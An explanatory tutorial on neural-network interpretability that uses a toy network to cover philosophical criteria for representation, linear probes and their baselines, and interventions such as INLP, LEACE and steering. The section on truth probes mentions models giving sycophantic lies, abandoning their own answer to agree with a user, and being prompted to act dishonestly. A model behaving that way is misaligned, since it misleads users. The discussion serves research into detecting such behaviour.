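# How to identify what a neural network's internal states represent, and how to test conceptual-role claims

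## What it means for an activation to represent something

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without anyone writing down its rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, but nobody quite knows how the finished program works. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they often claim that a pattern of numbers inside a network represents something, such as the plural, boiling water, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Neuroscientists make similar claims about brain cells, and philosophers about thoughts. We have to say what would make any of these claims true before we can test it.

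Conceptual-role theory, one of several philosophical accounts of representation, holds that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states, much as a chess piece is a bishop because of the moves it can make. Artificial neural networks are unusually well suited to testing such accounts because experimenters can read and change any number inside them.

### The numbers inside a network

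Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list. This output list is the layer's activation. It changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The activation is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A single entry is usually called a neuron or unit.

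Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word of a text, and nearly all of those are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts out as a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what follows as a long series of additions. At each layer an attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

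state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the modules have added up to that point. Every later layer reads from it, so it is an obvious place to look for representations.

What researchers look for there is usually a direction, a line through activation space along which some property varies. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction. One multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

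a · b = a1b1 + a2b2 + a3b3

and so on for longer lists. Longer vectors give larger dot products. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes that effect and leaves the cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Looking at an activation's entries one by one can miss a property that lies along some other direction. Inside an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, so a single neuron is arguably a natural unit there. The residual stream has no such preferred entries. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the outputs unchanged, so a property may lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite many counterexamples,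 including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Real activations have thousands of entries, but a toy network whose state has three is enough for most of the arguments below. The network takes a subject noun as input and outputs "is" or "are". Its upstream part turns the noun into a state (h1, h2, h3), and its downstream part turns the state into a verb. h1 is +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and h2 copies h1. h3 is +2 for a feminine noun, −2 for a masculine noun and 0 otherwise. The score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals 2 times h1.

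| Subject noun | h1 | h2 | h3 | "are" minus "is" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | is |
| queens | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | are |
| king | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | is |
| kings | +1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | are |
| table | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | is |
| tables | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | are |

The gap between the scores is the dot product of the state with (2, 0, 0). The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the favoured verb about 88% when the gap is 2 and each verb 50% when the gap is 0.

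The downstream part never uses h2 or h3, even though h2 separates singular from plural perfectly and h3 sorts the nouns by gender. Distances between states can mislead too. By cosine similarity, "queen" is closer to "queens" (1/3) than to "king" (−1/3), although the network answers "is" for both "queen" and "king". So even when a state has only three numbers and we can see everything the network does, the state's position may not show how the network uses it.

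### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. In that sense, every number between input and output is a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if every causal intermediary counts as a representation, the theory that minds work by representing things amounts only to the claim that something inside them matters to the processing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise reserves the word for internal entities that stand for something else, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two.

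Representation in the richer sense is meant to help explain what a network does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, ties it to the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. This is plausible for h1 and the choice of verb, but false for h2, because the network would choose just as well with h2 deleted. The richer sense is needed to ask whether a language model represents doctors as male, and whether this explains its odd reading of a pronoun. In the thin sense, the answer to the first question is yes for every activation in the model, so it can't explain the odd reading.

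A representation in this sense has a vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. Interpretability research often blurs this distinction by using the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers, which apply the word to curve detectors inside the network and elsewhere to the colour red or a dog's snout in the picture. Even among things inside the network, the word has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions in activation space and the learned units of a separate decomposing network among the word's current meanings.

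Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the contents and vehicles of representations call for different research. Research on contents might examine whether a model has any grasp of cause and effect, or only of which words occur together. Whether the model encodes the language of a text in one neuron or along a direction that combines several neurons is a question about vehicles. Contents also come in different kinds. Chalmers observes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts doesn't show which of the two a system represents.

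Harding adds that the single state (+1, +1, 0) carries no information on its own, just as a lamp that is always lit carries none. The state carries information only as one of a range of states the network could have been in, and only relative to some way of decoding them. Her primary vehicle is therefore the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. One pattern can carry several contents at once, as the toy's states carry both number and gender.

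### Harding's three criteria

Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as components that rival theories can share, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient conditions.

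Information here has its technical meaning. Let Z be the property and h the activation. Then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the nouns are plural, H(Z) is one bit. Looking at h1 removes the whole bit, and so does looking at h2. Looking at h3 removes nothing, provided that gender and number vary independently among the nouns. In a real network researchers estimate the quantity with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from activations.

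To represent the plural, a component must carry information about whether the noun is plural, as well as affect the output. Suppose the toy model had a fourth number that was 1 for every noun and slightly raised the score for "are". Deleting it would shift the odds for every sentence, but it would not represent the plural, because its value is the same for every noun.

The use criterion deals with the opposite case, which h2 and h3 illustrate and which is common outside toy examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from both brains and machines. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task never required.

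Harding tests whether a model uses the information an activation carries about a property by reducing that information, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the output gets worse. In the toy example, setting h1 to 0 makes the choice of verb random, while setting h2 or h3 to 0 has no effect. The damage must also involve the property being tested. Harding takes an example from a referee, in which a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the number of the subject. If the intervention leaves it with 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the model has got worse at the task but still handles number correctly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that when Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from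 a model's activations in 2022, its subject–verb agreement got worse.

Whether a state passes the test for use can depend on which vehicle the claim is about. Harding requires that the intervention reduce the information relative to every plausible way of decoding it. In the toy example, that means blanking both h1 and h2, because the number can be decoded from either. The choice of verb is then no better than chance, so the state as a whole passes the test, though each part of it might not.

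Misrepresentation is the hardest of the three criteria to motivate and the most disputed. The usual argument imagines a state in a frog's brain that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Millière and Buckner explain that if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. A state that can never be wrong looks more like a reflex than a representation. Harding also has a practical motive, since people study language models largely to explain their failures. She imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test that diagnosis, one can shift the activation towards "noun", leaving everything else unchanged, and see whether the model then accepts the sentence.

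The toy network can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its upstream part had learned to treat a final "s" as a plural marker. Then "news" would give h1 = +1, and the network would produce "the news are". Resetting h1 to −1 would correct the verb, but resetting h2 would not. Misrepresentation differs from having no representation at all. Because h1 carries no information about gender, it does not misrepresent gender.

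The intervention doesn't rule out that h1 was correct. It may represent *ends in "s"*, which is true of "news", and the error may come from whatever part of the network treats such nouns as plural. Harding can answer this objection only because she specifies the task and a measure of output quality in advance, and counts a state as incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the test as only a diagnostic. Because the test cannot supply a standard of correctness, it can support the claim that an error came from misrepresentation only once some theory has supplied one.

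Yetman drops the criterion altogether, arguing that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well by keeping to the highways. This is a fair objection to inferring misrepresentation directly from bad performance, but it doesn't solve the frog's problem, because both maps are capable of being wrong about Toronto.

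Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas an account of representation should cover a range of tasks, just as a map explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. In the toy example, h3 fails the test for use when the task is choosing a verb. If we attach a second output that reads h3 to choose between "he" and "she", h3 passes, although its values have not changed. We can say that h3 began to represent gender when the second output was added, or that it always did so for a wider system. Either way, a report that an activation represents gender is incomplete without a description of what the network does with that activation.

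Many working definitions in the field require less than this. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Roughly, this means that the structure carries information about the concept and the network uses that information. A component can meet this definition without it being clear what would count as the component misrepresenting something.

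### What fixes the content

The criteria test a content that somebody has already proposed, but they don't establish why it should be that content and no other. When h1 is +1, the noun is grammatically plural, the text is usually about more than one thing, and the correct verb is "are". Philosophers have four main kinds of answer to the question of which of these h1 represents, and each would require an experimenter to examine something different.

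Informational theories say that a state represents what reliably causes it, or what it reliably carries information about. The natural way to test between candidate contents is to find inputs for which they predict different values. "Scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair, so a value of +1 for "scissors" would be evidence that the state represents grammatical number rather than the number of objects. On a purely informational theory, h2 has the same content as h1 whether or not the network uses h2.

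Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and that its history determines this function. For a language model, that history is mainly training, as Millière and Buckner note, so evidence about what a state represents comes from what training rewarded. On this view, two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different things if their histories differed, and inspecting their current activations would not reveal the difference.

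Structural theories start from whole systems of states. A map represents a city because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground, and a dot on it means little without the other dots. Applied to a network, this means comparing the relations among many activations with the relations among the things they might represent. The system must also use this match. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a transformer's attention modules can do so because they compute dot products between vectors, which makes the relation between two states available to later steps. The toy network has no such operation. Its values of h3 put masculine, neutral and feminine nouns in order, but nothing in the network depends on that order.

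On conceptual-role theories, what a state represents depends on what leads to it and what follows from it, including, on many versions, which conclusions it supports. We can test such a claim by changing the state and checking whether the other states that should change with it do. By that standard h1 is a weak candidate for the concept *plural*, because it determines the verb but doesn't affect "these" or "they", or any conclusion about whether there is more than one of something. Versions of the theory also differ over how far the role extends. Harding mentions "long-armed" roles, which reach beyond the network into the world. If we count only the relations among h1, h2 and h3, the values +1 and −1 of h1 are interchangeable, because h2 would still copy h1 if they were swapped. +1 stands for the plural only because of its links to nouns and verbs.

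## Reading information out of activations with probes

Suppose researchers want to use a probe to find out whether a language model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They collect sentences and label each one's subject singular or plural. They run the sentences through the model without changing its weights and record the activation at one layer and one token position. They pair each activation h with its sentence's label z, then fit a classifier to most of the pairs and set the rest aside for testing.

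The classifier is usually linear. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(z | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W has a row of weights for each label, b has a constant for each label, and softmax makes the results positive and add up to 1. With two labels, the probe amounts to a single direction w, and the probability of "plural" depends on the dot product w · h. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training pairs. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the probe gives every correct label a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it always gives both labels 0.5.

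The probe's score on the pairs set aside is the one that matters. Papers report it as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every negative example above every positive one.

In the toy network, a probe that multiplies h1 by 2 gives the correct label a probability of 88% for every noun, so its accuracy is 100% and its loss is 0.13. A probe on h2 has the same accuracy and loss, although the downstream part of the network never uses h2. Training a probe on the whole state doesn't show which component the network uses either, because the weights (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) all give the same predictions. The usual penalty on large weights favours (1, 1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the direction the network uses.

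### When the probe learns the task itself

Suppose we use a probe to tell from the toy network's states whether a noun refers to a person. The value of h3 is +2 or −2 for people and 0 for tables. No linear probe can separate the two groups, because the people lie on both sides of the tables. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the absolute value of h3 and get every noun right. The states contain the information, but this probe extracts it with a computation that the network never does, and a large enough probe might do nearly all the computation itself.

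Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

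| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task and is far better at memorising. It also often tags names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, perhaps because it combines separate signs that the word is plural and that it is a name. Such an error may come entirely from the probe, even though it looks like a misrepresentation in the network.

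Selectivity can also change how layers rank. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort behind a probe's accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of t labels without any compression, which costs log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both parties then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels:

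description length = t log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations)

where each p comes from the probe as trained up to that point. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, an early probe already predicts them well and the later blocks cost little.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. When they varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length therefore improves on accuracy, but it cannot distinguish h2 from h1, because the two are always equal and so have the same description length and selectivity.

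### The information is already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A network computes its activations R from the sentence S, so the activations cannot contain information about a property T that the sentence lacks. In terms of mutual information, I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so I(T; R) = I(T; S). On this argument, a perfect probe would measure only how much information sentences contain about T, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

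Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. The entropy of the labels minus a probe's expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and activations, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, whatever its size. They see no reason to penalise memorisation either, since learning words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks have a related weakness, because a word's random tag depends only on the word, so any activation that preserves the word carries full information about its tag. This weakness affected the results of *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its method, which prompts the model itself for the tags, scored 74% on random tags. That made it look like the least selective of the probes, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

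Pimentel and colleagues then compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors had a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain over fastText was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because a BERT vector determines which word it stands for, and the word determines the fastText vector. The estimates were negative because the probes, trained on limited data, had not extracted all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a proper account of how easily information can be extracted, but they did not supply one.

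Their argument assumed that different sentences never share an activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of this for transformers that predict the next token. If the weights start from ordinary random values and the network's functions are smooth, then with probability 1 any two different prompts produce different states at the last token, even after training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a state. They also recovered 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, using an algorithm that works from left to right and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state.

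This makes the information criterion almost empty if taken literally. For example, a prompt's final state carries information about whether the prompt contains a prime number of letters, because the state preserves the prompt and the prompt determines the answer. (The toy network is different, since "table" and "chair" would give the same state.) Layers differ in how easily a given kind of probe can extract the information.

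Harding therefore accepts only probes that plausibly decode the activation as later layers might. She suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both conditions as open to revision. Choosing a probe then means guessing how later layers use the activation. If information is easy to extract only in certain layers, that also suggests looking for a representation there.

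A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model starts writing it. When the model reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a probe with hidden layers reached 0.76. But the probe with hidden layers did worse than the linear one at predicting a related target, the model's success rate on a question.

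### Better baselines

Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a check on probes. Newer controls target the shortcut a probe is likely to use in a particular experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

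Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes up the comparison between activations and inputs directly. A floor is the best score one can get from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling is the best score one can get from the whole input. The useful quantity is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, which requires working out how much the studies really differ from one another. Garg then used probes to predict the total weight of evidence in the studies, and scored them by R², the share of the variation they accounted for. On a new mix of studies, the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the activations still captured about as much of the available information as before. The ceiling had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen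 from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%.

Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and users' demographics. A probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up against this baseline, but the text largely explained the probe results behind others.

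### Probes on new kinds of data

Even a simple probe with a good baseline can detect the wrong property if two properties occur together in its training data. A probe for "plural" trained only on plurals like "queens", "kings" and "tables" may have found a direction for words ending in "s". It would score perfectly on held-out nouns of the same sort but fail on "news" and "children".

Truth probes have failed in a similar way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to separate true from false statements about simple facts, which were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of such statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they labelled true statements false and false ones true. One explanation is that the early layers represent something like whether the named things belong together, which adding "not"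 doesn't change. Probes from the middle layers handled negation correctly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark as saying that earlier probes with this weakness may have detected features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a wider range of statements, using the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement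 went against what the user expected. A probe trained on data from these prompts scored 0.28 on ordinary truths.

A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain had failed to find it. Poor transfer doesn't rule out such a direction, as they say, but the joint probe may have combined several narrower ones. If truth lay along one direction for facts and another for sycophantic answers, the sum of the two would separate true from false in both cases. They also found that pushing activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction to produce true answers.

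The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they will transfer. In the toy network, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are at right angles but agree on every noun, because h1 and h2 always vary together. Ying and colleagues correct for this with

similarity of A and B = (wA · ΣwB) / √[(wA · ΣwA)(wB · ΣwB)]

where Σ records how the entries of the test activations vary together. For the two toy probes it gives 1, where the ordinary cosine gives 0. In their experiments it explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the cosine.

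Some probes generalise well. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a direction that predicts, from the question alone, whether a model will answer correctly. The direction was derived from trivia questions and transferred to other datasets better than the alternatives did, except on a set of school mathematics problems. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a model confuses which items in its prompt go together. Without retraining, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed. This held for all six models, and for five of them when two of the changes were combined.

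When a probe fails on new data, the activations often still carry the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes for whether an answer was correct could still do well when trained and tested on the same dataset, even where transfer between datasets had collapsed. The activations carried the information in each dataset but encoded it differently. Good transfer is stronger evidence than a good score on familiar data, because new data breaks some accidental correlations, though not those that hold in every dataset.

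### When a readout counts as a "world model"

Researchers sometimes use probes to argue that a network has learned a model of the world, such as the layout of a game board or the positions of cities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* The world w produces an input α(w), from which the network computes an activation f₁(α(w)). Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the state of the board. The activation contains a world model if some readout g recovers that description:

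g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Without restrictions on g and φ, any network would qualify, because one could pick any g and call its output a description of the world. So g has to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear maps, and φ must also be simple, or at least understandable to a person.

Two further conditions rule out less obvious trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Li and colleagues point out that simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map in a language model is not enough to show that the network learned it. Garg's floor is a graded version of much the same condition. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the output, since otherwise the task may have forced the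 network to include it.

Grammatical number in the toy network fails both conditions. If the noun enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which noun it is, a linear map on that list can give any noun any label, so it can read number from the input. Number can also be read from the output, from the difference between the two verbs' scores. Gender is absent from the output, but a linear map can read it from the input too.

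Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output. They imagine an activation with two parts, where one contains a perfect world model but later layers read only the other. In the toy network, h2 is like the part that later layers ignore. The verb can still be predicted from h2 for every noun the network receives, because h2 equals h1. Showing that the verb doesn't depend on h2 requires a state where the two values differ, such as (+1, −1, 0), which no noun produces. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing states outside the range that real inputs produce, which means changing the activations by hand.

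A good probe result on its own supports only Harding's information criterion. It shows that the activation carries information about the property in a form this kind of probe can extract, on inputs like those in the test set. The result is informative about the network's own processing only if the probe scores higher on the activation than the same kind of probe does on the input. It does not show that the network uses the information, that the state could misrepresent the property, or that the state represents this property rather than another correlated with it in the data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. The 94% accuracy shows only that a linear classifier could extract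 the truth of those statements, or something correlated with it, from layer 12.

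## Testing what a network uses by changing its activations

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in an activation by running the network up to some layer, changing the activation there, and running the remaining layers on the changed version. The crudest changes delete a property or push the activation in some direction. More precise changes replace part of the activation with its value from a different input, which lets researchers predict the exact output in advance.

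### Removing a property

If a network uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well once that information is gone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT with iterative null-space projection, or INLP. The method trains a linear probe for the property, then deletes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

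h′ = h − (w · h)w

After this, the probe can no longer predict the property, but another probe may still predict it using a different direction. INLP therefore repeats both steps until no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

In the toy network, the first probe for number will probably use the direction (1, 1, 0). Since h1 and h2 are always equal, deleting that direction sets both to 0, and the network gives "is" and "are" 50% each. If the first probe happened to use h2 alone, the network would still choose the correct verb after the first deletion, but not after the second, which would remove h1. Either way, the test correctly shows that the network uses the state's information about number, but not that it uses h1 rather than h2.

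Elazar and colleagues removed information about each of six properties from BERT's last layer. The input included the word the model had to output, and before any removal the model got 94% of words right. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases start didn't reduce accuracy, although a probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and loss of accuracy across the six properties was only 0.085. Six points can't establish much about the correlation in general, but phrase starts are a clear case of information that a probe can read and that this part of the model doesn't need.

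The results for some other properties are less secure, because INLP can remove far too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. To remove syntactic dependencies (the grammatical links between words), INLP needed 779 projections, although BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Random removal on that scale did even more damage than INLP:

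| Property removed | INLP (%) | Random, same number (%) | LEACE (%) | Random, same number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

The figures are BERT's accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before any removal. With the newer eraser, LEACE, the targeted removal always lowered accuracy more than the random one. The original conclusion therefore holds for these properties, but the effects are much smaller than they appeared with INLP.

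*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probing with a single formula:

h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. Σ^(−½) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the classes still differ on average, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. After this edit, every class has the same average activation, and no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls this property linear guardedness. Of the methods of this general form that achieve it, LEACE changes the activations least.

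The guarantee covers only linear probes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear ones may still recover the property. In the toy network, h3 separates people from tables only by its absolute value, and it averages 0 for both groups. LEACE would therefore leave the states unchanged if used to remove that difference. If the later layers took the absolute value of h3, they could still use the difference, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that they didn't depend on it.

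Harding objects more generally that INLP picks directions only for how well they predict the target property, then deletes whatever else the network encodes along them. Her test of use requires leaving the rest of the activation alone, which she checks by testing whether probes for other properties still make the same predictions. If one of those probes relies on directions that overlap with the deleted ones, its predictions will change. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions.

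*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates how much deleting one property's direction damages another's when the two overlap. If the directions are v and u, with cosine similarity ρ, deleting v leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the squared length of u, which is 19% when ρ is 0.9. A skewed linear map could delete v and keep u intact, but it would have to stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. If the two directions coincide, no linear map can delete v and keep u.

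Correlations in the data can mislead experimenters even when the network represents two properties separately. Suppose that h1 tracked a final "s", h2 tracked grammatical number, and every plural in the labelled data was regular. INLP would delete both, the verb would become random, and the experimenter would conclude that the network uses number when it uses only spelling. Comparing the result with random directions wouldn't expose the mistake. Elazar and colleagues' second control gives the property's true labels back to the model and retrains the final layer to use them. That wouldn't help either, because on these nouns the labels for number are also labels for the final "s". Harding suggests testing on inputs that have only one of the two properties, such as "news" and "children". Where experimenters can't separate the properties, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the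 activation represents.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activation:

h′ = h + λw

Adding (2, 0, 0) to the toy network's state for "queen" gives (+1, −1, +2), and the verb changes to "are". Adding (0, 2, 0) doesn't change the verb. Steering and erasure are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a concept away by subtracting an activation's component along the concept's direction is the same operation as erasing it with LEACE, provided the activations already average 0 and vary equally in all directions.

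Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction represents anything. In the earlier example, raising the uninformative fourth number far enough would turn every verb plural. Failed steering is equally hard to interpret, because the network may use the same property along another direction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites several studies in which the best directions for reading a concept differ from the ones that change it.

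*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) examines how readable and usable information develop during training. Xun studied six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. Xun tested eight copies of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of short-answer task. For each copy, Xun trained a linear probe for the answer, then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to that of the highest-scoring alternative. For comparison, Xun made edits of the same size along random directions.

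From step 1,000 onward, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every size of model. The models' own outputs took much longer to separate them. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. Steering had almost no effect throughout training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, its effect was within two standard deviations of that of the random edits. Four of the five exceptions made the right answer less likely, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, made the right answer more likely, but this effect was gone by step 16,000.

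Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The results show that a direction can be almost perfectly readable and still be nearly useless for steering. They don't show that steering starts working later, because it never worked for long, and at the end of training none of the six models responded reliably. Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 cases suited to a comparison of order, but the paper counts a case as suitable only if its milestones came in the expected order.

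The probes' early success is also hard to interpret. Xun didn't probe the models before training, so the probes may have recovered information from the text that even a random network would pass on. At step 1,000 the models could barely do the tasks, so there was little behaviour to steer.

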